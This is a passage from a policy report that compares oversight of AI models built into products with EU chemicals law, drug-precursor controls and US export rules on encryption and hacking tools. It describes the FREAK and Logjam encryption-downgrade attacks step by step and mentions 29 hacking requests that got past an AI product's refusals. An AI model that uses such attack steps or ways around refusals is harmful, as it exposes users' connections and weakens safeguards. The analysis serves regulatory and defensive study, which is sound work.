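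The best-founded worry is that lists help attackers. In the US AI Safety Institute's tests, attacks written for a particular model succeeded far more often than existing ones, so knowing which model a product uses helps an attacker. A list of components also shows which other software to study for flaws. But secrecy offers limited protection, because an attacker with access to WardNote can try attacks made for each of the leading models in turn. The hospital has no comparable way to find out what it has bought. Wan and colleagues considered a related worry about describing how companies protect a model's weights from theft, and concluded that the amount of detail their index requires reduces security little or not at all. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to receive that point. This is only indirect evidence about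 products, since protecting weights is a different problem from protecting a hospital tool.

Some fields are much riskier to share than others, so they don't all have to go to the same readers. WardNote's maker could print the model's name on the product page, where it would help an attacker very little. It could give hospitals the exact version, the list of components and the error rates under a confidentiality agreement. Only the integrator's engineers and the provider of Heron 2 should get the wording of the 29 hacking requests that got past WardNote's refusals, because they can fix the problem.

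## What chemicals law shows

Chemical companies have sent their customers records like WardNote's for decades, and inspectors have measured how good those records are. The European Union's main chemicals law is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which took effect in 2007. The EU can ban a substance under REACH, but the law mainly requires companies to find out how a substance can harm people and tell the next buyer.

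REACH is mainly about accidents, such as a worker breathing in too much vapour. Separate laws, aimed at people who intend harm, restrict who can buy certain ingredients of bombs and illegal drugs, even when those ingredients come in cleaning products or cold medicines.

### How a solvent reaches a furniture factory

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). At ten tonnes or more, it must also assess the substance's safety. If the substance is hazardous, the assessment must include exposure scenarios, which describe how customers can use it safely, including for how long and with what ventilation, gloves or masks. The company attaches these scenarios to the safety data sheet, a standard 16-part document on topics such as hazards, ingredients, storage and first aid. ECHA calls the combined document an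 "extended" safety data sheet.

Suppose a company makes 200 tonnes of a hazardous solvent a year and expects customers to use it in glue. Its scenario allows workers to brush the glue on for up to four hours a day, with gloves, beside a fan that removes 80% of the vapour. A glue maker buys the solvent, mixes it into its product and passes these conditions on with its own safety data sheet. A furniture factory then buys the glue and wants to spray it instead of brushing it on. Spraying puts far more solvent into the air, and the scenario doesn't cover it.

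The factory has 12 months to deal with the mismatch, according to ECHA. It has several options:

- It can tell the glue maker about the spraying and ask for a scenario that covers it. The glue maker may have to pass the question up to the solvent company.
- It can go back to brushing, within the conditions on the sheet.
- It can use a different glue, or find a supplier whose scenario covers spraying.
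- It can assess the spraying itself and write its own safety report.

If the factory asks and the solvent company concludes that spraying can't be made safe, the company must give its reasons in writing to both the factory and ECHA. It may keep supplying the factory only if it includes those reasons in the safety information. The factory can still decide to spray, but only on the basis of its own report.

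Before it starts, the factory must also notify ECHA, as *Title V Downstream Users* (2011) sets out, and it must keep its report up to date. A factory that uses less than a tonne a year can skip the report but must still notify ECHA. The Irish regulator's guidance, HSA's *Downstream Users*, recommends a web form for this, so the notification is not much work. Writing the assessment is harder, and ECHA publishes a guide of more than 50 pages to help companies do it.

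For some differences from the scenario, a factory can avoid a new assessment by calculating that its workers are equally safe. This is called scaling, and it is allowed when the supplier provides a method. Suppose the solvent company's method multiplies the hours of work by the share of vapour that escapes. Its conditions for brushing are four hours of work with 20% of the vapour escaping, so the limit is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. A factory whose workers brush for eight hours beside a fan that removes 90% of the vapour gets 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is within the limit.

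A buyer that learns of a new hazard, or finds that the recommended precautions don't suit the work, must also tell its supplier. When a supplier learns something new that affects safety, it must send a revised safety data sheet to everyone who bought the substance in the previous 12 months.

### The 0.1% rule

Suppliers pass safety data sheets down only as far as the last business that handles the chemical, so someone who buys a finished chair doesn't get one. REACH has a simpler rule for finished objects, which it calls articles, covering about 250 "substances of very high concern". Many of these can cause cancer, harm fertility or build up in the body. If one of them makes up more than 0.1% of an article's weight, the supplier must give business customers enough information to use the article safely, including at least the substance's name. Consumers have to ask for this information, and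 the supplier must then provide it free of charge within 45 days.

The hard question was which object's weight to use when calculating a substance's concentration. For example, a 600-gram toy bear might have a 5-gram plastic nose that contains 20 milligrams of a listed substance. The substance is 0.4% of the nose but only 0.003% of the bear. If the whole bear counted as the article, sewing the nose on would end the duty to disclose the substance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a part that is an article in its own right remains one inside a larger product, so the nose counts separately and the toymaker must disclose the substance.

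A parent in the EU therefore has a right to know about 20 milligrams of a chemical in a talking toy bear's nose, but not which AI model generates the toy's speech.

In practice, customers often don't get the information they have a right to. A toymaker that buys noses from a factory abroad has to ask what is in them, and that factory may have to ask the company that sold it the plastic. In a pilot project whose results ECHA published in 2019, inspectors checked nearly 700 articles and found listed substances above the threshold in about 12% of them. Of the companies supplying those articles, 88% had not given their customers enough information.

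### What inspectors found

National inspectors run joint projects in which they check the same things in each country. In one project, from May 2011 to March 2012, they visited 1,181 companies and looked at 4,500 safety data sheets. According to ECHA's *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*, 67% of the companies were breaking at least one rule of REACH or of the related law on classifying and labelling chemicals. About half of the sheets had defects (ECHA, 2019), some of them in the sections on hazards, ingredients and worker protection.

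A 2017 project is more useful for judging the whole system because it followed the information along the chain. ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) covers its 898 inspections in 29 countries. Here "suppliers" are companies in the middle of the chain, like the glue maker, and "users" are companies at the end, like the furniture factory.

| What inspectors found | Share | Number of companies asked |
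|---|---|---|
| Users that had received no extended safety data sheet | 24% | 519 |
| Of such users, those that had not asked their supplier why | 92% | 131 |
| Suppliers that had found a use their own supplier didn't cover | 43% | 258 |
| Of those, suppliers that had not reported it up the chain | 70% | 110 |
| Users working outside the conditions on the sheet | 10% | 364 |
| Of those, users that had written their own safety report | One company | About 36 |

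Some of the 36 or so users may have acted lawfully, for instance because they used less than a tonne a year or were still within their 12 months. But almost nobody used the option of making their own assessment, which looks like the most important safeguard in the law.

Companies were much better at objecting to precautions. Of the suppliers that thought the recommended measures were unsuitable or unnecessary, 98% told the company that had sent the sheet. One plausible reason is that companies pay for an unnecessary precaution every day, while an uncovered use costs them nothing until an inspector visits or somebody gets hurt.

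Much of the information was also poor. ECHA's staff examined 50 of the safety reports that manufacturers and importers had written and found serious recurring faults, such as wrong estimates of exposure. Where inspectors compared the scenarios sent to customers with those in the safety report, 63% were exact copies, so the faults reached customers too. Most companies sent every customer the same set of scenarios, and a third of the sets contained more than ten. Inspectors said the wording was often too vague to follow. They also complained about conditions that customers cannot check, such as a percentage efficiency for a ventilation system like the furniture factory's fan.

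Inspectors chose which companies to visit, so these rates don't describe the whole EU market. They also checked mainly whether information was present, so the error rates probably understate how often it was wrong.

The latest inspection project on safety data sheets, in 2023, covered more than 2,500 sheets in 28 countries. Companies supplied the sheet in 96% of cases and nearly always in the right language, but 35% of the sheets did not comply with the rules, ECHA reported in its podcast. Inspectors judged some of the content incorrect or implausible in 27% of the sheets, and 18% lacked required exposure scenarios. About 19% of suppliers had no routine for sending updates to recent customers.

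ECHA's officials compared the 35% with 52% in the 2011–12 project and saw progress, though they warned that the projects had checked different things. The comparison is also flawed because ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* gives 52% as the share of companies with faulty sheets, not the share of sheets. The later estimate that about half of the sheets were defective is a better starting point, and it still suggests an improvement, though a slow one for a document that the EU has required for more than thirty years. Marko Sušnik of SMEunited, which represents small businesses, said on the same podcast that buyers should treat a chemical with a bad sheet as "basically broken" and complain to the supplier.

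### The revision that the Commission dropped

The Commission announced in October 2020 that it would revise REACH, partly to improve the information companies submit. It produced a draft in September 2025, but its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected it that month. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

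The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, says that the chemical industry is struggling with high energy costs and foreign competition, and that reopening the law would leave companies uncertain for years. The Commission will therefore adjust the details through committees of national officials instead, a decision Germany's chemical industry association welcomed. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that Commission members had met industry 93 times and civil society only 14 times. In November, ministers approved simpler rules for labelling chemicals and put off revised classification rules until 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

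The committees could standardise safety data sheets and turn them into digital records. This would make updates easier to send, although delivery already works, and make it easier to find empty fields by computer. It wouldn't do much about wrong hazard classifications, which a computer can't distinguish from right ones.

The Council's paper also describes the most recent inspection project, which focused on imports. In 2,603 checks, inspectors found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, which makes it hard for buyers to get good information about those substances.

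### Dangerous ingredients in ordinary goods

The EU's explosives precursors regulation, which has applied since February 2021, controls the sale of chemicals that could be used to make explosives. It controls sales because a safety data sheet cannot stop a buyer who wants to cause an explosion. Many of these precursors also have ordinary uses.

The regulation sets a concentration limit for each restricted chemical. For example, anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide, a bleach and disinfectant, at up to 12% by weight. Between 12% and 35%, a member of the public needs a licence, and only some EU countries issue them. Above 35%, the public can't have it. Before granting a licence, the authority considers why the person needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the person will store it, and any criminal record.

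Businesses may buy stronger products for their work, but the seller must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use of the chemical, and keep this information for 18 months. Each company must also tell the next one in the supply chain that the product is restricted, so that the shop at the end can't claim it didn't know.

Some other chemicals are so common in household and farm products that restricting them would be impractical. Anyone can buy these, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases, as they must with the restricted chemicals. The regulation lists signs to look for, such as a customer who can't explain the purchase, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to show identification. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours.

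Williams and colleagues see this regulation as a possible template for AI. They suggest that model providers might report suspicious activity and vet or license customers who want to modify a model significantly.

The United States restricts some cold medicines because criminals can use pseudoephedrine, the decongestant in them, to make methamphetamine. Under a federal law passed in 2006, a shop may sell a customer no more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day, and the customer may buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days. The shop must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, ask for photo identification and record the sale. People with colds rarely need more than these amounts, so the law causes honest customers little inconvenience beyond a wait at the counter.

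Customers can get around a shop's daily purchase limit by buying from several shops. Many states later required pharmacies to use a shared electronic log, which flags a sale for refusal if the customer has already reached the limit elsewhere.

### What happened after the closures of 1995

The best evidence on precursor controls comes from an earlier and more drastic step. In May 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies thought to supply more than half of the precursors for methamphetamine made in the country. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the consequences in *The War on Drugs* (2009), mainly using California records of hospital stays, drug treatment and arrests.

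| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to the old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions related to amphetamines | Fell by 50% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to the old level within 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell by 50% | Close to the old level within 18 months |

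Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

This was a single event, so there is some risk that something else happening at the same time caused the changes. But several independent measures all moved sharply just after the closures, which makes coincidence unlikely. The closures clearly worked for a while. They stopped working because producers found other suppliers and other ingredients, including some the law didn't yet cover.

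Someone who looked only at the price would have concluded after four months that the closures had failed, even though hospitals were still seeing fewer patients. A study of AI safeguards could mislead in the same way if it measured only how quickly people regained access to a model.

In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg studied limits on the sale of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. States introduced the limits at different times in the mid-2000s, so the researchers could compare states with and without them. The limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by about 36%, but the study found no sign that people used less of the drug or that drug arrests fell. The small local laboratories that bought their ingredients in pharmacies made only a small share of the supply. Large producers, many of them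 in Mexico, did not depend on American shops.

The limits still did some good because they stopped amateurs, whose home laboratories cause fires and poison the people living there. But they had little effect on the organisations that supplied most of the drug. Checks on embedded AI models could easily have the same result, stopping a curious teenager but not a well-funded group that can set up a company and pass as an integrator.

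### How far the comparison holds

| | Chemical | Model behind an API | Model with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hazard depends on | Composition, concentration and exposure | Requests, tools and safeguards | The same, and the user can remove the safeguards |
| Effect of being a small part of a product | Usually less dangerous | None | None |
| What the supplier sees after the sale | Very little | The traffic, unless a cloud host or a no-retention agreement hides it | Nothing |
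| What happens when supply stops | Existing stocks run out | Use stops at once | Use continues |

The concentration thresholds used in chemicals law are poorly suited to AI models. A concentration limit works for hydrogen peroxide because a weak solution is less dangerous than a strong one and a laboratory can measure the difference. A frontier model inside a talking bear is as capable as the same model inside a coding assistant. The toymaker's instructions may restrict it to bedtime stories, but someone who gets past them can use the model's full capabilities. A rule that exempted products in which the model was a minor feature would therefore make little sense for frontier capabilities. The court's reasoning about the bear's nose is a better guide because it applies to the part regardless of the size of the whole.

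The closest equivalent to a weaker chemical solution is a weaker model, or the restricted version that some providers give to customers they haven't vetted. A regulator could in principle limit what such a version can do. But it would need a test of dangerous ability as dependable as a measurement of concentration, and the evidence on fine-tuning and added documents suggests that a test result for the model alone may not hold for the product.

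**Safety data sheets** are a partial guide for AI models. Acetone bought in 2017 is the same as acetone bought today, so a correct sheet stays correct until somebody learns something new about acetone. But a model can change overnight under the same name, and an integrator can change its behaviour with a paragraph of instructions. There is also no equivalent of scaling, which lets the furniture factory work out that a better fan makes up for longer hours. Nobody has a formula for whether a better filter makes up for giving a model access to email, so an integrator has to test the combination.

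The duty to update recent customers would transfer easily to AI models, because a provider already has the address of every company that pays it directly. It would also fill a gap, since the EU's minimum list of documentation for integrators doesn't include notice of a new version.

REACH is also stricter than the EU AI Act about uses that the supplier didn't plan for. A company that sells a solvent but can't support spraying it has to explain why to both the factory and ECHA. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the maker of an AI system can rule out high-risk uses in a sentence, without giving reasons, and then owes no help to a customer that uses the system that way anyway. If makers had to give reasons, they would have little extra work, and customers would know what to test. The requirement might also deter makers from ruling out uses merely to avoid the high-risk rules.

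**Licences and identity checks** are a closer match, since vetting customers for graded access to models already resembles licensing buyers of strong peroxide. Chemical sellers check a buyer's trade and purpose as well as identity, which is more than most model providers asked of PIRG's imaginary toymaker. In both industries, the checks don't cover the buyer's own customers, which is a weakness.

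Quantity limits are less promising for AI models. Nine grams of pseudoephedrine a month is enough to treat a cold but too little for a drug producer, while there may be no usage limit that separates legitimate users of a model from criminals. A single answer about a software flaw can be enough for a criminal, whereas a hospital may send millions of legitimate requests. Limits could still slow attacks that need many attempts.

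The duty to report suspicious customers may be the most useful part of chemicals law to borrow. An EU shop must report a suspicious purchase of hydrogen peroxide within a day. The maker of a coding assistant that can find software flaws has no similar duty under the AI Act to report suspicious customers. The pharmacies' shared log is also relevant, because a customer can spread requests across two clouds and a direct account, much as a buyer can visit ten shops.

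Both ideas would need changes to work for AI. A shop sells restricted chemicals to a handful of people a week, but classifiers raise so many false alarms that AI companies would have to report accounts with a pattern of bad requests, not single requests. A shared log of people's conversations with AI would also be far more intrusive than a list of who bought cold medicine. A list of accounts that providers had closed for serious misuse, with the reasons, would reveal much less, though a company listed by mistake would need a quick way to get off it.

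An API provider clearly has more control after the sale than a solvent company does, so the bulk supplier doctrine fits the provider less well. The provider can close a customer's account after a complaint, but a solvent company can't stop a drum of solvent from working once it has been sold.

How much this helps depends on the alternatives, as it did in 1995. The two closed companies had supplied more than half of the market, yet the price recovered in four months. After OpenAI cut off FoloToy, FoloToy's bear was soon on sale with a different chatbot listed. For frontier capabilities, even a temporary interruption can be useful. If a model that finds software flaws is out of criminals' reach for a year, the owners of that software have a year to make lasting repairs, whereas a year's shortage of methamphetamine has no comparable lasting benefit.

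A provider loses track of model weights once they are downloaded, much as a supplier loses track of a chemical once it is sold. Controls on precursor chemicals still work because producers run out of ingredients and have to go back to a supplier, who may refuse them. Weights are not used up, so somebody who has downloaded a model never has to go back, and any check has to come before the release.

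In the REACH inspections, only one of about 36 companies that worked outside the stated conditions had written its own assessment, and their suppliers had no practical way to make the others do so. An API provider has more control, and could also refuse to enable fine-tuning or a risky tool until the integrator submitted test results for the finished product. The provider would have to read those results, because unchecked forms would soon become unreliable, as a third of Europe's safety data sheets are.

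## Export rules for encryption and hacking software

Chemicals law controls who can buy dangerous ingredients, and export control applies a similar check to goods leaving the country. It covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones, and for decades these have included software that ends up inside ordinary products. Governments once treated encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a weapon, but every phone now has it. Hacking software is harder to control because the people who defend computers need it too.

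### Lists, licences and deemed exports

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of controlled items and gives each type a code. An exporter checks the code and the destination country to see whether it needs a licence, which is permission for particular exports, or qualifies for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Many exports need neither.

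Much of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. The group had 41 members according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and India has joined since. Russia is a member, but China is not. The members have had shared lists since 1996 and revise them each year by consensus, so a single state can block a change. The group itself issues no licences, and each member has to write the lists into its own law, which can take years.

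Under US law, sharing controlled source code within the country can count as an export. For example, if someone at a Boston company shows the code to a colleague from India who is on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. This is called a deemed export, and a conversation about controlled technology can also be one. The rule covers source code, which people can read and change, but not finished programs. Published software is generally outside the export rules, though encryption software must meet extra conditions.

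### A controlled part inside a larger product

American export law can apply to a foreign-made product because it contains a controlled American component, but not if the component's share of the product's value is below a de minimis threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets this threshold at 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few, such as Cuba and Iran. American content counts towards the threshold only if it would need a licence to be exported to the same destination by itself. It is valued at its market price, which is usually what the foreign company paid. A software maker can include forecast future sales in the value of its product.

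For example, a Swedish company might write a program for running factory machines. It pays $150,000 for an American component that needs a licence for most destinations, and $200,000 for another that needs one only for embargoed countries. It expects to sell $1 million of the finished program:

$150,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 15%

| Destination | Expected sales | Controlled content | Share | Limit | Do US rules apply? |
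|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries | $1 million | $150,000 | 15% | 25% | No |
| Most countries | $500,000 | $150,000 | 30% | 25% | Yes |
| Embargoed country | $1 million | $350,000 | 35% | 10% | Yes |

The program is the same in all three rows, and the second differs only in that the company expects to sell less of it. When the rules apply, the company may not need a licence, but it still has to check the destination, the buyer and the use, much as an American exporter would.

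The rules are stricter for encryption. US rules apply to a foreign company's encryption technology, meaning the know-how for designing or making encryption products, if it incorporates any controlled American encryption technology. For finished encryption software and hardware, the company can use the percentages only if the American part has already qualified under the US rules for encryption exports or is an approved mass-market product. It does not have to count open-source code that meets certain conditions.

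The likely reason is that price is a poor measure of what encryption does. A component that costs 2% of a product can provide all of its secrecy. The special conditions also mean that the US government has usually had a chance to learn about the component before another company builds it into a product. AI models raise the same problem. A security company might spend $3 on a model for every $100 of sales, and the model could still find most of the software flaws. A threshold based on price would exempt that product.

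### How the encryption rules gave way

In the early 1990s the US government controlled strong encryption as a munition, because it could hide the messages of foreign governments and criminals from American intelligence agencies. The FBI investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the free email encryption program PGP, from 1993 to 1996 for exporting munitions without a licence, as Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) recount in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research ... At Risk*.

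Companies could still sell encryption abroad if they weakened it. In 1995, the browser company Netscape developed SSL, a method for protecting web connections. DigiCert's *FREAK* explains that the rules limited exported SSL products to 512-bit RSA keys. RSA is a widely used encryption method, and anyone who can split the large number in an RSA public key into its two factors can break the key. Researchers first publicly factored a 512-bit number in 1999, so for most of the decade probably only a well-funded agency had a chance of breaking these keys.

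An American browser with strong encryption might connect to a foreign server with weak encryption, or the reverse. SSL therefore supported both strengths, and the two computers agreed on one at the start of each connection. A rule meant for foreigners thus became part of a technical standard that everyone used, including Americans.

The Commerce Department took over responsibility for most encryption exports in 1996. A timeline in Heninger's *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* shows that the department loosened the rules for mass-market and open-source software in 2000. By then, companies outside the United States were selling strong encryption, and online shops and banks depended on it. Continued limits would have cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from many people who wanted it. Under an odd distinction that survives from the old rules, a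 printed book of encryption source code is outside US export control, but the same code on a disk is exempt only if it is publicly available and meets certain conditions.

A product now qualifies as mass-market if it meets four tests:

- Shops sell it to the public without restriction, whether over the counter, by post, by phone or online.
- The user can't easily change its encryption.
- The user can install it without much help from the supplier.
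- The maker will give the authorities technical details if they ask.

None of these tests measures how strong the encryption is. A phone app with excellent encryption can pass, while a specialist product that uses its own, weaker encryption method may need a government review.

Many products that fail the mass-market test qualify for License Exception ENC, the standing permission for encryption. Its duties increase with the sensitivity of the product:

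| Product | Before export | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Most mass-market products | The maker classifies it | Usually no report |
| Ordinary business software | The maker classifies it | A yearly list of products, unless BIS has classified them |
| Certain chips, digital forensics tools and non-standard encryption | The maker asks BIS to classify it, a 30-day procedure | Sales reports twice a year in some cases |
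| More sensitive products, such as tools for breaking into networks | The same, and a licence for some customers | Sales reports twice a year in many cases |

The yearly self-classification list is due on 1 February (Braverman and Wong, 2024). It is a spreadsheet that goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security and an encryption coordinator, according to the bureau's *Annual self-classification*.

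BIS arrived at these rules by removing requirements in stages. Until 2010, even the less sensitive products needed a technical review and a 30-day wait before export, followed by sales reports twice a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) replaced these steps with an electronic registration and the yearly list. In 2021 it dropped the list for most mass-market products, as the law firm note *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* describes.

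Controls on frontier capabilities would probably come under similar pressure. An ability that only two models have this year may be in dozens of ordinary products in three years, some of them made abroad. Licensing each sale would then cost a lot and stop very few people from getting it. A control may still be useful in its first year, but this is a reason to plan a review date from the beginning.

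### The weak keys that remained

Companies had little reason to remove the export versions after 2000. Keeping them let old browsers and servers connect, and new browsers were never supposed to choose them.

On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that made new browsers use the weak keys anyway. A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. Both need an attacker who can intercept the connection, for example by controlling a café's wifi. Logjam works like this:

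1. The browser asks a website for a strong connection. The attacker changes the message so that it asks for the export version.
2. The server still supports the export version and replies with a 512-bit number to build the key from.
3. The attacker changes the label on the reply, so the browser takes the short number for part of a normal strong connection.
4. The attacker works out the key and can then read or alter everything that passes, including passwords.

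FREAK was similar but relied on a bug. Some browsers accepted a weak RSA key that they had not asked for, as Green explains in *Attack of the week* (2015). Logjam used a flaw in the standard itself, because the server's signed reply didn't state which version it belonged to. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, measured how many servers still accepted export keys:

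| Servers with encrypted web connections | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Among the million most popular sites | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All | 26.3% | – |

Adrian and colleagues also report that 4.9% of trusted servers supported the export version Logjam uses, so the 3.4% figure may be slightly low.

In the FREAK attack, researchers spent about $100 to break an export key used by the website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). This gave them no access to the agency's internal network. In the Logjam attack, most of the computing depends only on a number that the server uses, and 92% of the vulnerable servers used one of two numbers. After a week of computing for each number, Adrian and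 colleagues could break a connection in about a minute. Apache, a popular web server program, added the more common number in 2005, five years after the US had relaxed its export rules.

These percentages count servers that would accept a weak key, whether or not anyone attacked them, and a FREAK attack also needed a vulnerable browser. The share of trusted servers open to FREAK fell fairly quickly from 36.7% to 6.5%, but only from 9.6% to 8.5% among the most popular sites. Threatpost later reported that about 1% of servers still supported the export version that Logjam uses. But in March 2016, according to Heninger, another attack that exploited 1990s encryption, DROWN, affected 25% of popular sites.

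Adrian (2016) argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that export regulations weakened the design of the standard enough to harm people who use modern encryption. The evidence supports most of this claim. Programming mistakes and neglect also contributed, but without the export limits, attackers would probably have had no weak versions to exploit.

Weak encryption endangers the people who use it, whereas an AI model that refuses to write attack code doesn't normally make a hospital's notes less safe. A closer parallel to weak encryption is an early model version with poor safeguards that a provider keeps available so that older products keep working. Somebody may find a way to send requests to it years later.

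### Controls on intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar members added hacking and surveillance tools to their lists. Privacy advocates supported the change because authoritarian governments were buying commercial software to spy on activists and journalists. The members defined "intrusion software" by what it does. Under the definition, its maker must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also do at least one of the following:

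- extract data from the device, or change data on it
- change the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside

The members controlled the systems and software for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, apparently so that researchers could still exchange samples of malicious code.

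BIS published a draft US version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions. BIS would normally have refused a licence for a product that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. The draft stated that the controls covered penetration testing products, which companies use to break into their own networks and find weaknesses, and unpublished research on software flaws.

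The regulators drafted the rule this way partly because the United States had committed to controlling everything on the shared lists, and because the same tools could help a foreign government attack American networks or persecute its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that it already controlled most of the affected products because they contained encryption, and it planned to issue broad licences for some buyers and destinations. It also asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

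Bratus and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that changing a program's normal path is a basic, everyday programming technique. Microsoft's Detours, a set of tools for altering other programs as they run, fits the export controls' definition, and companies use it to repair security flaws and monitor software. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how Windows ran. The controls would also have covered programs that generate attacks automatically, although researchers use these to work out which flaws are most urgent to fix.

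Deemed exports made the problem worse. An American security company could have needed a licence before its staff discussed an unpublished flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office, even though criminals who had found the same flaw would not have waited for a licence.

BIS received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register (2021), the main complaints were that the definitions were too broad, that honest companies would need too many licences, and that the control on technology could cripple research. People involved in the original negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to curb commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that researchers exchange. But that intention did little to protect researchers, because companies have to follow the written definition, and BIS had read it as covering penetration testing.

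Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, objects to judging software only by its technical abilities and ignoring how people use it. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration" instead, meaning software that secretly sends out data without permission from the user or administrator. This describes spying much better because it excludes antivirus software, which runs with the owner's consent. It would miss ransomware that locks files without sending them anywhere, but the 2013 controls were not aimed at ransomware.

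### The narrower rule

The United States returned to the Wassenaar group to renegotiate the text instead of adopting its own draft. In December 2017 the group published three changes. The control on hardware and software now applied to "command and control", the means of directing an intrusion. The control on technology no longer covered information people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. Tools that only deliver basic software updates became exempt.

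BIS put the revised controls into US law with a rule that it published in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. To keep most trade free, it created License Exception ACE, for "Authorized Cybersecurity Exports":

| Export | Position under the exception |
|---|---|
| To most buyers in most countries | No licence |
| To a government on the US lists of countries of concern | Licence, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
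| To a private buyer in a country such as China or Russia | Licence, except to report a flaw, respond to an attack or supply hacking tools to certain favoured buyers |
| To an embargoed country | Licence |
| To anyone, if the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission | Licence |

The test in the final row comes closest to separating defenders from attackers. Both may use the same tool in the same way, but the defender has permission from the system's owner. The same test would suit a coding assistant that can find software flaws. An exporter has to judge the buyer's plans at the time of sale, while a provider that can see a model's traffic may notice when those plans change.

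The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments, which suggests the changes had met most of the objections, although people may also have lost interest after six years. One company complained that it would have to check whether researchers abroad worked for a government before talking to them. BIS replied that without this check, governments of concern could get the tools through people acting for them (Federal Register, 2022). It accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but expected such cases to be few.

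Certain hacking tools with encryption features fall under the encryption rules, and License Exception ENC originally had no condition about the owner's permission. A company could therefore have added encryption to a hacking tool and exported it under this easier exception. BIS closed the gap in May 2022 by adding the same condition to ENC for these tools. Rules for AI products could leave a similar gap if they let a maker avoid a control on security tools by selling the same capability as part of a general office assistant.

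### Delay and information

Critics have strong evidence that both controls did harm or could have, but there is also an argument that such controls achieve something.

In the 1990s the export limits probably delayed the spread of strong encryption. American companies dominated the browser market, and many of their foreign customers got export versions with weak encryption. Bratus and colleagues say that export restrictions harmed the practical progress of encryption. Intelligence agencies would have considered some of that delay a success, but there is no public record of how many useful messages it allowed them to read. The delay mainly affected people who obeyed the law or used whatever software came with their computer, since anyone determined to have strong encryption could download PGP.

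At least one government has used its licensing power over surveillance software. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general licence that had let the Italian company Hacking Team sell its spying software outside Europe, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales. Italy acted after hackers had published the company's internal emails, so the licensing system had not uncovered the problem by itself.

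There is better evidence that controls keep governments informed. Encryption companies send filings to BIS and to a coordinator at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. For the most sensitive products, the government gets technical details before the first sale and learns about many of the sales afterwards. BIS also used export records to estimate the reach of its 2021 rule. In the affected product categories that already existed, it counted 980 shipments in 2020, worth $39 million. Of these, 120 shipments (12% of the total and 5% of the value) went to countries where the exception would generally not apply. It had no such records for the new categories of hacking tools. The figures show that the government knew where these products went, but not whether that knowledge prevented any harm.

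BIS dropped the reports on most mass-market products but kept those on sensitive ones, which suggests that it found the latter more useful. A similar yearly list of products built on models with frontier capabilities would take integrators little effort to file. It would also give regulators a record of which companies sell those capabilities and in which products, which the EU and US laws on AI don't provide.

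## Export controls on AI models used over the internet

US export law covers goods, software and technology that cross a border or pass to a foreign national. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers the use of an AI model through an API. A foreign buyer of an exported hacking tool receives a copy of it, whereas someone using a model through an API receives only its answers, and the model itself may never leave a data centre in the United States.

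### Remote use before June 2026

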